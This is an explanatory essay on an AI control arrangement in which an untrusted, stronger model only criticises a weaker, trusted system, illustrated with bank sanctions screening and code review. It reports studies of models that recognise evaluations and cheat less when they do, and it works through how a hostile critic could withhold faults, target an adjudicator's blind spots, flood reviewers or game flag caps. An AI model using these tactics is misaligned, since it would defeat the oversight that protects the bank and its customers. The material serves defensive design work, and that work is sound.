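# Using a stronger, untrusted AI model only as a critic of a weaker, trusted system

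## What the arrangement is and why anyone would use it

Many organisations depend on an automated system that they have tested for years and understand well, though its abilities are limited. A newer, stronger AI model may be able to spot this system's mistakes. But nobody has established what goals the newer model has, and a capable model with bad goals could do a lot of damage if it made the decisions itself. One compromise is to let the stronger model only point out faults in the existing system's work, without the power to make decisions or act on its objections.

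The arrangement draws on two fields of AI safety research. The use of critics comes from scalable oversight, which studies how people or weak models can supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for the supervisor to check directly. The working assumption that the critic might be hostile comes from AI control, which studies how to prevent harm from a model even if its aims turn out to be bad.

### The four parts

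The *trusted system* is the simpler, vetted system that makes the decisions and acts on them. It could be a set of rules, a statistical model or a small language model, and it keeps running whether or not it receives criticism.

The *untrusted critic* is the more capable model. It reads the trusted system's inputs and outputs, and perhaps its rules, and is allowed only to report faults. A *flag* is a report that a particular output or part of the trusted system is faulty. A *false flag* is a flag on something correct, whether the critic raised it by mistake or deliberately. A *withheld fault* is a real fault that the critic finds but does not report. Outsiders often won't be able to tell a deliberate false flag from a mistaken one, or a withheld fault from one the critic missed.

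The *adjudicator* decides whether to uphold a flag. It can be a person, another model, or a program that runs a test. This role is important because the critic is more capable than the trusted system and quite possibly more capable than the adjudicator too. Some flags will be too hard for the adjudicator to decide, so the arrangement also needs a *default rule* for what happens to those items. The organisation might let the original decision stand, or it might suspend the decision, which gives the critic more power.

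A *repair* is a change to a decision, or to the trusted system itself, made in response to an upheld flag. It can range from reversing one decision to rewriting a rule. In the strict form of the arrangement, someone other than the critic works out the repair.

Banks, for example, are not allowed to process payments for people and companies under sanctions, so their software compares the names and addresses in each payment with official lists. Suppose a bank has vetted such a program, which decides whether to release or hold 10,000 payments a day. It gets 100 of these decisions wrong, either holding an innocent customer's payment or releasing a sanctioned party's, and nobody at the bank knows which 100. A stronger model may flag decisions for review.

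Those figures are invented, but the gap in ability is real. Screening programs often rely on fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings of characters are. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, compared fuzzy matching with large language models on 2,756 pairs of names or addresses. On average, the language models produced 92 percent fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy method and raised detection by 11 percent. The pairs were test data rather than a bank's live traffic, and another language model had helped write the near-miss names. The language models were more than 10,000 times slower than fuzzy matching, so Allen and Hatfield propose sending them only the uncertain cases. The language model would then decide those cases itself, whereas a critic would leave all decisions to the old program and object to some of them.

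OpenSanctions, which compiles data on sanctioned people and companies, already uses something close to this. Its *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026) describes a trial in which conventional matching software finds two watchlist entries that may refer to the same party. One language model decides whether they do, and a second is instructed to act as a senior colleague looking for reasons to doubt that decision. When the two models disagree, a person decides. The second model is there to catch errors, and nothing in the design guards against it acting maliciously.

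### Where the idea came from

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two strong models argue over a question in short statements while a human judges which of them said the most true and useful things. A judge who would never have found a flaw alone may still recognise it once an opponent points it out. In the paper's example, a novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, is good. But the novice can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, then ask the first for its answer, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues left that as an empirical question, and researchers are still testing it, for instance in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*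 (2026).

Researchers first used model-written critiques to help human evaluators. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes models trained to point out flaws in summaries. People who were shown eight critiques of each summary found 50 percent more flaws in model-written summaries than people without help. When a human author had deliberately planted a subtle flaw, the critiques raised the share of people who spotted it from 27 to 45 percent. The models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at saying what the flaw was, and this gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. Although nobody accused these models of hiding flaws, a critic that deliberately withheld them would produce much the same results.

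In both of these lines of work, strong models produced most of the output being examined. Here, a strong model criticizes a weaker system that is already in charge. The closest published description is in *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with executable rules. In the pattern called "Model as Critic of the Rules", a model reads a proposed rule change and the decisions it would alter, and reports those that contradict the stated reasons for the change. Its remarks start a review but never change a rule or a conclusion. The software keeps a remark only if it names a decision that actually changed and quotes the stated reasons word for word. A person must deal with every remark before the change goes through.

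In a pilot with a small open model, the critic found a planted contradiction in 29 of 30 reviews and made no remark in 29 of 30 reviews of clean changes. Handschuh and colleagues point out that the changes were short and the defects plain. All 34 of the critic's remarks passed the quotation check, which guards against a careless critic but not against a hostile one that could quote accurately and still mislead.

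### What "trusted" and "untrusted" mean

A trusted system doesn't have to be accurate. The screening program gets 100 payments wrong every day, but the bank still trusts it. The bank has good reason to think that the errors are ordinary and that the program is not working against it.

There are two reasons to believe this of a system: people have vetted it by reading its rules, testing it and watching it run, or it is too weak to pursue a hidden plan. A string-matching program, for example, has no concept of the bank. A small language model is a less obvious case, but it too may lack the necessary abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, uses similar grounds to identify models that could safely judge another. A developer can use an earlier generation that it has already aligned, or a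 model that is incapable of colluding.

Developers can test whether a model is too weak to scheme, meaning to covertly pursue goals that the developer did not intend. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, also from Google DeepMind, measures two abilities that it describes as prerequisites for scheming. Situational awareness is the ability to work out facts about one's own deployment and use them, and stealth is the ability to reason about oversight and get around it. A model that fails such tests very likely could not scheme successfully.

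A stronger model may fail on both grounds. The bank can hardly call the critic weak, since it wants a critic that understands things its own program does not. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that arguments based on inability might soon stop applying to new models.

The remaining option is to vet the model. According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a developer must be able to say with confidence that training did not reward attempts to subvert the developer's controls, that strong tests suggest no propensity for such attempts, that the model made none during internal use, and that anyone watching would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred. This last condition is getting harder to meet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that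 several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, and that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

Tests are also losing some of their value, because models increasingly recognise them. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, the internal states of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 suggested that it took the situation for a test and let that shape a substantive choice. For three earlier models the figure was between 32 and 36 percent. Cheema objects that Anthropic says little about which way the behaviour shifts, or by how much.

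In a small experiment by a forum writer, one added line telling Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment was part of a benchmark cut its rate of cheating from 34 to 7 percent (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The same line cut the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment took a couple of days, and its author calls it tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models and found that all of them did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results considerably, whether or not the description was true. Doing worse in a test doesn't imply bad intent, but the gap makes test results a poor guide to behavior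 in real use, and vetting relies on them for that purpose.

An "untrusted" model is one that the evidence hasn't shown to be well behaved, though many untrusted critics may be entirely so. The arrangement is for organisations that cannot tell whether their critic is well behaved and would rather not assume that it is.

### What it buys and what it costs

The main reason to use this arrangement is to gain access to the stronger model's knowledge, and criticism can convey a surprising amount of it. *Opera* (2026), a study of critics for AI coding agents, used a critic to turn a stronger model's expertise into training material for a weaker one. On unfamiliar code, the weaker model then performed as well as it did when trained directly on the stronger model's outputs. Criticism is also easier to check than to produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of a contract several thousand pages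 long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI system flags a few lines as faulty, a person can quickly judge whether they are.

Using the stronger model only as a critic also limits what it can do. Shah and colleagues argue that a model that only evaluates outputs has far fewer ways of influencing the world, which significantly limits the risk. They are discussing a model that judges another powerful model, and they worry most that the two will collude, with the judge keeping quiet about the other's misconduct. A string-matching program cannot collude, so that danger is mostly absent here. The critic could still keep quiet about ordinary faults or flag faults that don't exist.

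This arrangement limits quality, because a decision can only be as good as the trusted system and its repairs can make it. The limit is not very restrictive in payment screening, where there are only two outcomes, so if a flag against releasing a payment is upheld, the bank knows to hold it. It is more restrictive when the trusted system drafts contracts. The critic may be right that a clause is defective, but someone on the trusted side still has to write a better one and may not know how. The stronger model could perhaps have written an excellent clause, but the organisation has chosen not to use it that way. The organisation also loses the benefit of any correct flag that the adjudicator cannot understand.

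Unneeded criticism takes up reviewers' time and can also cause mistakes. *Opera* found that the more capable coding agents made better use of a critic's feedback on tasks they would otherwise have failed, but also more often went wrong on tasks they would otherwise have solved. The arrangement is worth these drawbacks when a hostile decision would be far worse than a mediocre one. Otherwise, an organisation might reasonably let the stronger model do the work.

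### Three designs that are easy to confuse with it

This arrangement is most often confused with its reverse, in which a weak overseer checks a strong actor. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a strong model answers a question, a much smaller model criticises the answer, and the strong model then revises it. With a critic about a quarter of its size, one model's score rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent on a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5 to 52.0 percent on a set of hard science questions. These results are useful for improving competence, but the design offers little protection against a strong model with bad aims, because that model writes both the first and final answers and decides how to use the criticism. Researchers in AI control give the weak overseer more authority, such as the power to call for an audit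 or to replace a suspicious action with a safe one. The strong model still acts, however, so safety depends on catching a bad action in time.

In another design, the critic's objection blocks an action automatically. Handschuh and colleagues call this the "Fail-Safe Union" and illustrate it with a payment desk. Fixed rules and a language model each give a verdict of release, hold or block, and the strictest verdict wins, so the model can make an outcome stricter but never looser. If the model fails to answer, that counts as a hold.

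Handschuh and colleagues cite results from a hackathon entry that processed 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should have refused to pay. The model alone paid 178 of the 300, the coded checks alone paid 89, and the combination paid none, while holding up 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices. In an earlier blind run, before its developers had added some of the checks, the combination let through 29 bad invoices out of 600. This looks very good as protection against fraud, but no adjudicator reviews an objection before it takes effect, so a hostile model could block any or all payments. They advise against using the pattern when the stricter outcome is itself harmful, as with a withheld emergency call. An arrangement that does have an adjudicator becomes more like this one if it blocks by default whenever the adjudicator is unsure.

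An adviser can have a large effect on a system's results, even though it seems the most modest of the three. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a cheaper model carries out a task and consults a stronger one when it gets stuck. The stronger model returns "a plan, a correction, or a stop signal". It never uses tools or writes anything that the user sees. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, the small model Haiku scored 41.2 percent with an adviser and 19.7 percent alone. More than half of the higher score depended on the advice, so it matters whether the adviser is trustworthy.

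The adviser reads the entire record of the task before giving its advice, which is usually about 400 to 700 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). According to Anthropic's documentation, *Advisor tool*, the newest Opus model's advice reaches the working model in a form that the customer's software cannot read. Anthropic offers the tool as a way to save money. It was not designed to contain an untrusted model and would be a poor choice for that purpose, because the weaker model has little basis for refusing the advice and nobody else has to approve it before it takes effect.

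The line between a critic and an adviser is not always clear. If a payment can only be released or held, flagging the release amounts to proposing a hold, and the only difference between the two designs is the adjudicator. When there are more possible outcomes, a critic that writes its flags in free text can easily go from pointing out an error to also recommending a fix. If the people making the repair simply copy that recommendation, the critic has become an adviser without anyone deciding that it should.

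## How much harm a hostile critic can still do

Each reversal that follows an upheld flag either corrects an error or creates one, so a simple formula gives the number of errors that remain:

errors with the critic = errors without it − true flags upheld + false flags upheld

A true flag here is one on a decision that really is wrong.

### When the critic means well

The bank in the earlier example makes 10,000 payment decisions a day and gets 100 wrong. Suppose a well-meaning critic flags 80 of those 100 and also mistakenly flags 2 percent of the 9,900 right decisions, which is another 198. Only 29 percent of its 278 flags are correct, because right decisions far outnumber wrong ones.

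Suppose also that the adjudicator upholds 90 percent of true flags and 10 percent of false ones. The bank then corrects 72 errors and introduces about 20 new ones, which leaves about 48. The critic roughly halves the number of errors, even though most of its flags were mistaken.

A weaker adjudicator would wipe out this gain. If it upheld 70 percent of true flags and 30 percent of false ones, the bank would correct 56 errors, create 59 and end the day with 103. The critic helps only if its ratio of true to false flags is higher than the rate at which the adjudicator upholds false flags divided by the rate at which it upholds true ones. With the better adjudicator, the critic must raise more than one true flag for every nine false ones. With the weaker one, it must raise more than three for every seven, and this critic raises slightly fewer.

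Medical studies suggest how often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. In about 7 percent of the aided judgements, the AI was wrong and an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer too. Some of these experts might have changed their answers without the AI. On average, the experts' estimates still became more accurate.

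In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, an AI that was right just over a quarter of the time would leave average accuracy unchanged. This is reassuring only if the AI's mistakes are accidental, because a hostile AI could choose to be wrong every time.

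### When the critic is hostile

If we assume the worst about the critic's intent, as AI control research does, the critic reports none of the 100 real faults and flags only correct decisions.

With no flag cap, a hostile critic can flag all 9,900 correct decisions. The adjudicator upholds 10 percent of these flags, which creates 990 new errors and brings the total to 1,090. The bank would probably run out of reviewers first. At ten minutes a flag, the well-meaning critic's 278 flags take 46 hours of work a day, while 9,900 flags would take 1,650 hours, or about 200 people working full time. The default rule would then settle most of the flags. These flags do no direct harm if the rule lets the original decisions stand, but if it suspends flagged payments, the critic can halt nearly all of the bank's business without persuading the adjudicator.

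Much smaller numbers can overwhelm a review team. The security team of Node.js, a widely used open-source project, received over 30 vulnerability reports in one month, which was more than it could handle. It now restricts reporters who lack a good record.

Suppose the bank caps flags at 278 a day, which is enough for the well-meaning critic. If a hostile critic picks its targets at random, the adjudicator upholds about 28 false flags and the day ends with 128 errors, which the bank could probably tolerate.

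However, the figure of 28 depends on the critic choosing at random. The adjudicator's 10 percent error rate is an average. The adjudicator may be almost always right about most payments and almost always wrong about a few kinds, such as those involving names with several accepted spellings. A critic that can predict these mistakes will use all 278 flags on them. The bank then has 278 new errors instead of 28, and 378 in total.

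A general bound follows from this. Let *K* be the flag cap and *V* the number of right decisions that the adjudicator can be talked out of. Every new error uses up one flag and one such decision, so

new errors ≤ the smaller of *K* and *V*

In the example, *V* is 990 if the adjudicator's mistakes depend only on the payment, so the cap of 278 sets the limit. If the adjudicator could be persuaded to reverse only 50 right decisions, the limit would be 50 however many flags the critic had. The average error rate doesn't give the limit, since an adjudicator who was wrong about 3 percent of right decisions, or 297, would have the same worst case under this cap as one who was wrong about 10 percent.

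*V* is also difficult to measure. The bank would probably estimate it from false flags that a well-meaning critic raised by mistake, but a hostile critic can choose its wording as well as its targets. People's error rates can change a lot when a source they trust is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and estimating *V* from those cases would have been badly misleading. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent.

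Some direct evidence suggests that the pattern of a critic's errors can matter more than their number. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied critics that guide a search for the best machine-learning set-up by choosing which option to try next. They deliberately corrupted the choices of a good source of guidance. Replacing every choice with a random one lowered the result by less than 0.005 on a measure of accuracy that runs up to 1. Choices that always pointed towards bad options were much more harmful, although on most of the main datasets the search could tolerate them until they made up 60 to 90 percent of the rounds.

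A critic can also do harm without anyone intending it. When Du and colleagues used a small language model as the critic, with no instruction to mislead, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. These searches always kept the best option found so far, so a bad choice wasted a turn but could not undo earlier progress. Payment screening lacks that safeguard, so a bad reversal at the bank replaces a right decision with a wrong one.

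### Choosing the cap

Computer scientists have a standard way to assess advice that might be malicious. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (2019) gives each decision method two scores, one for when the advice is correct and one for when an adversary wrote it. A method that ignores the advice gets the same score both times. The bank's options can be compared in the same way, assuming that a hostile critic can persuade the adjudicator to reverse 990 correct decisions unless flags are perfectly checkable.

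| Arrangement | Errors a day, well-meaning critic | Errors a day, hostile critic at worst |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 100 | 100 |
| Cap of 100 flags | 81 | 200 |
| Cap of 278 flags | 48 | 378 |
| No cap | 48 | 1,090 |
| Cap of 278, all flags perfectly checkable | 20 | 100 |

The last row shows an ideal case in which every flag comes with conclusive evidence. The adjudicator would then uphold all 80 true flags and no false ones. A hostile critic could only withhold reports of faults, which would leave the bank no worse off than without a critic.

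The other rows can be used to work out how likely hostility has to be before the bank should do without the critic. If all errors cost the same, a critic with a cap of 278 prevents 52 errors a day if it isn't hostile and adds up to 278 if it is. Even on worst-case assumptions, the critic still reduces errors on average if the chance of hostility is below about 16 percent. With a cap of 100, it prevents 19 errors or adds up to 100, so lowering the cap reduces both the benefit and the possible harm but leaves the threshold at about 16 percent.

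*Prophet Inequality with Conservative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for a player who sees offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each on the spot. The player also has predictions of the offers, which an adversary may have chosen. The player is guaranteed one share of the best possible result when the predictions are accurate and another share in the worst case, and the two shares cannot add up to more than 1. Trusting the predictions more therefore lowers the worst-case guarantee by as much as it raises the other.

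A low cap on flags gives the bank much better odds than this if the critic can put its surest flags first. Suppose 60 of a well-meaning critic's best 100 flags are true. The adjudicator then corrects 54 errors and creates 4, which leaves 50 fewer errors a day. A hostile critic could add 100 errors a day, so the bank comes out ahead on average if the chance of hostility is below one in three.

### Caps that reward success

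Many real caps on challenges penalise only those that fail. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* explains that Major League Baseball gives each team two challenges to the umpire's calls at the start of a game, and a team loses one only when a challenge fails. In the system's first season, 54 percent of challenged calls were overturned, according to TSN's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut season* (2026). The rule works well because a machine measures where each pitch went, and players can't change the measurement by arguing.

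Companies that pay outsiders to find security flaws use similar rules, though people judge the reports. According to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*, a researcher whose record falls short of a company's standard gets three trial reports, and the allowance resets to three whenever a report is accepted. Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* restricts accounts with less than 50 percent accuracy to six submissions a week and exempts those with a proven record. These rules are a sensible way to control careless reporters.

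These rules would produce the wrong result if applied to the bank's critic. The bank sees only which flags the adjudicator upheld. The well-meaning critic has about 92 of its 278 flags upheld, or 33 percent, so the 50 percent rule would restrict it. A hostile critic that can predict the adjudicator's mistakes has every flag upheld and would qualify for an exemption. If upheld flags didn't count towards the cap, it could flag all 990 vulnerable decisions without reaching the cap.

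Every flag therefore has to count toward an untrusted critic's cap, whether or not the adjudicator upholds it. The critic's good record should raise the cap only if that record is based on something other than the adjudicator's opinion, such as a later investigation that established who a customer really was.

### Limiting the cost of each reversal

The flag cap limits the number of new errors but not the harm each one does, and a hostile critic would target the decisions where errors do the most harm. The bank could limit this harm by requiring a second approval, from someone the critic can't influence, before any flag can hold up a payment of more than $20,000. With a cap of 278, the critic could then wrongly delay at most $5.56 million of payments a day. In general, the most harm the critic can do is the maximum number of new errors multiplied by the most harm a single error can do.

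Reversals in the other direction could be far more serious. Suppose 20 of the bank's right decisions are holds on payments by sanctioned parties. Persuading the adjudicator to release just one of those payments might do more damage than delaying hundreds of innocent customers. As in the Fail-Safe Union, the bank could let flags turn a release into a hold, but not the reverse. The critic could then no longer help customers whose payments the program had wrongly stopped.

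The bank might also catch a hostile critic by tracking the results of its flags, but this would take time, and the critic could do harm in the meantime. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) studied a community whose members, some of them malicious, repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. His protocol limits the loss from each malicious member over the first *k* dealings per member to an amount proportional to *ρk*<sup>2/3</sup>, where *ρ* is the most one dealing can gain or lose. The average loss per dealing therefore shrinks over time.

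Christiano also proved that no protocol can guarantee losses below the order of *ρ*√*k* per malicious member, because honest members need that much bad experience to distinguish malice from bad luck. Both amounts are proportional to *ρ*, which is another reason to limit the loss a single reversal can cause. The bank is in a harder position than Christiano's community, whose members find out what they gained or lost from each dealing. It may never learn that a payment it released went to a sanctioned party.

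### Where the bound fails

The calculation treats the bank's decisions as independent, but a wrongly held payment to a small business might leave that business unable to pay its own suppliers. One upheld flag would then cause several failures. The adjudicator's mistakes can also be connected. If it once accepts that an innocent company is the sanctioned firm with a similar name, it will probably do so again for every payment to that company. The cap still limits the number of reversals, but the estimate of 28 errors from random flags becomes an average over many days with few errors and a few days with very many.

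The bound also assumes that an upheld flag reverses only one decision. If the bank responds by rewriting a matching rule, a single flag could affect any number of payments. Even without a rule change, one complaint may cover many items. Google's *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* describes a group that got more than 100,000 businesses' websites removed by submitting thousands of bogus copyright claims against competitors. In its court complaint, Google (2023) counted at least 65 accounts and more than 117,000 targeted web addresses, and said the group aimed to remove rival sellers from Google's search results.

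TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* reports that Google won by default because none of the defendants came to court, so no trial tested its claims. Limiting the number of complaints would have done little, since each could list many web addresses, and a limit per account would have failed because the group could open more accounts. The bank should therefore cap the total number of payments that flags from all copies of the critic can affect.

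Finally, the bound assumes that the bank's earlier checks stay in place. Suppose the program makes 160 errors a day and staff catch 60 of them, leaving 100. If the staff stop checking because they expect the critic to find problems, a critic that never raises a flag leaves the bank with 160 errors. Neither a flag cap nor perfectly checkable flags would prevent this.

People seem to look less carefully when they have an aid. *Automation*, a report for NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks. Some had a monitoring aid that announced events needing a response, and they knew it could miss some. Of six events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events against 84, because the aid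 was usually right. A hostile critic could stay silent much more often, or on the cases that matter most.

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found a similar effect among specialists. When a simulated AI wrongly labelled chest X-rays of lung cancer patients "normal", radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in 21 to 33 percent of readings, depending on how they received the AI's results, compared with 2.7 percent without the AI. These percentages are very uncertain because the comparison used only five radiologists and four X-rays. A "normal" label is also a stronger signal than a critic's silence, though staff who know that the critic reads every payment may treat the two alike.

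It is less clear that people lose the skill itself. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of an AI that points out polyps. They found no significant change in the doctors' unaided detection rate after the doctors stopped using the AI, although they cite an earlier study that found a decline. Their result suggests that a bank could go back to its old checks if it dropped the critic. It is less reassuring about the period when the critic is running, because a doctor who can still find polyps alone may search less carefully with the AI on.

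## How well AI critics find faults, and how often they invent them

The figures for the bank's well-meaning critic are made up, but researchers have measured how real critics perform. Most studies are about computer code, where bugs are common and people can often check whether a reported bug is real.

Researchers measure critics by *recall*, the share of real faults that a critic flags, and *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct. The bank's critic has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 29 percent.

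These studies tested critics that were meant to be helpful, so the results show how many faults a critic can find. An untrusted critic with the same ability might report far fewer faults or invent more.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that points out bugs in code. Nobody knows every bug in an ordinary program, so it is hard to tell whether a critique has missed one. The researchers therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

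The contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one taken from the contractor's own description. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it contained invented problems or trivial complaints, and how good it was overall.

The researchers used the overall scores to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because contractors disagreed more about which critiques were good.

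This method trains a critic to write critiques that contractors rate highly, even though those critiques are not always accurate. The contractors knew about the inserted bug, so they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it, but they had no such knowledge to help them check its other claims.

Contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases when reviewing code with errors that ChatGPT had made by itself. The human critics were also contractors, typically with five years' experience of the programming language, and they spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues think the human critics did worse mainly because they made fewer comments.

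The researchers also tried CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again while looking at the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time.

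The critic probably helped both by picking out answers that were more likely to be bad and by showing reviewers what to look for, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. In the other 76 percent of cases, reviewers thought the critic's objection was either wrong or too minor to matter much.

### Why catching more bugs meant inventing more

A critic is often unsure whether code is faulty. If it reports only the problems it is almost certain about, it will miss many bugs. If it also reports weaker suspicions, it will catch some of those bugs but make more false claims. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely both to catch a given bug and to contain an invented one. Models that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones.

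McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust the balance between finding real bugs and making false claims. For each piece of code, a search procedure generates 28 candidate critiques and scores them with a reward model, adding a bonus for each passage a critique objects to. A larger bonus produces longer critiques that identify more real bugs but also make more false claims. The researchers say they don't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT.

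Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer, though still more than people working without it. They started from CriticGPT's critique and often deleted some of its comments, but less often added their own. This made them much like adjudicators, except that CriticGPT wasn't trying to fool them.

In OpenAI's experiment on flawed summaries, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022) also found that people who used a model's critiques were almost as accurate as people who didn't. The people who wrote the deliberately misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the flaws reported with the model's help to be valid, compared with 73 percent of those reported without it.

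### When the system being criticised is weaker

Saunders and colleagues also compared models of different strengths by having each write summaries and then criticise them. Stronger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were harder to criticise. People found nothing to criticise in fewer than 15 percent of the weakest models' summaries and in more than 30 percent of the strongest models'. Overall, as models got stronger, their ability to criticise improved faster than their summaries became harder to criticise.

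As a model that criticises its own work gets stronger, it gets better at finding faults, but its own faults also get harder to find. In the arrangement considered here, only the critic gets stronger. The trusted system's faults stay as easy to spot as before, so each new critic should find a larger share of them, which is one of the better reasons to expect the arrangement to work.

This argument has limits. The trend was less clear on artificial tasks such as adding numbers and alphabetizing words, and Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think it was fundamental. Some faults also result from missing information. If the bank's records lack a customer's date of birth, a stronger model that reads the same records still can't tell whether the customer is the person on the sanctions list.

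### When a finding is worth showing

By late 2025, an AI reviewer was reading every code change at OpenAI. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they want it to make the comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

where P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right.

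Suppose that correcting an error saves the bank $100, checking a flag costs $10, and a false alarm does another $20 of damage on average. A flag with an 80 percent chance of being right is worth 80 − 10 − 4 = $66. A flag with a 10 percent chance is worth 10 − 10 − 18 = −$18, so the bank would be better off not seeing it. A flag breaks even when its chance of being right is 25 percent.

The well-meaning critic's 278 daily flags, of which 80 are true, are worth $1,260 in total. Its best 100 flags, of which 60 are true, are worth $4,200. The other 178 cost $2,940 more than they save, so the bank does better to check only the best 100, even though this lowers recall from 80 to 60 percent as it raises precision from 29 to 60 percent. But if each error cost $1,000, the break-even precision would fall to about 3 percent, and the bank would do better to check all 278.

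OpenAI chose precision over recall for its reviewer because developers tend to ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms. It favors recall in the automated checks it uses when training models to write code, where false alarms are more acceptable. A bank mainly worried about releasing money to sanctioned parties might also prefer recall.

The formula is harder to apply to an untrusted critic because the bank can't rely on the critic's own estimate of P(correct). A hostile critic could report certainty about every false flag. An instruction to report only serious and certain problems also makes it easier for a hostile critic to hide faults, because leaving one out then looks like ordinary caution.

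When OpenAI's reviewer leaves a comment, the author changes the code in 52.7 percent of cases. The reviewer commented on 36 percent of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46 percent led to a further change, compared with 53 percent of comments on human-written changes.

These percentages don't measure precision, because an author can ignore a correct comment or make a needless change in response to a wrong one. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Several times, Trębacz thought a comment on their own code was wrong and needed an hour of checking to find that it was right, much longer than the ten minutes per flag in the bank example.

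### Measurements from 2026

AI reviewers improved quickly during 2026. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. They asked models to review the changes without telling them that there was a bug, and counted a bug as caught if one of a model's top five findings described it. The best model, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9 percent of the bugs for about $3 a review. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, caught 47.7 percent.

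The models also ranked their findings well. Of the bugs they found, 89 percent were among their top three findings. This suggests that a well-meaning critic would lose little under a fairly low flag cap.

Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the code was merged, and 64.2 percent of those found only later. Yang and colleagues calculate that the model and the original reviewers together would have caught 82.1 percent. That combined figure depends on the mix of bugs in the test, which they built so that the human reviewers had caught half.

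The models' performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on 800 further changes from two private codebases at a large company. One reason is that only 23 percent of the bugs in this private code were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46 percent in the open-source projects. A bank's screening program would probably be more like the private code, since a critic would need to know a lot about the bank's customers and procedures to judge the program's decisions.

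Yang and colleagues measured only recall. Claude Opus 5 reported about six problems per change, but the test doesn't show how many were real, apart from the one that matched the known bug.

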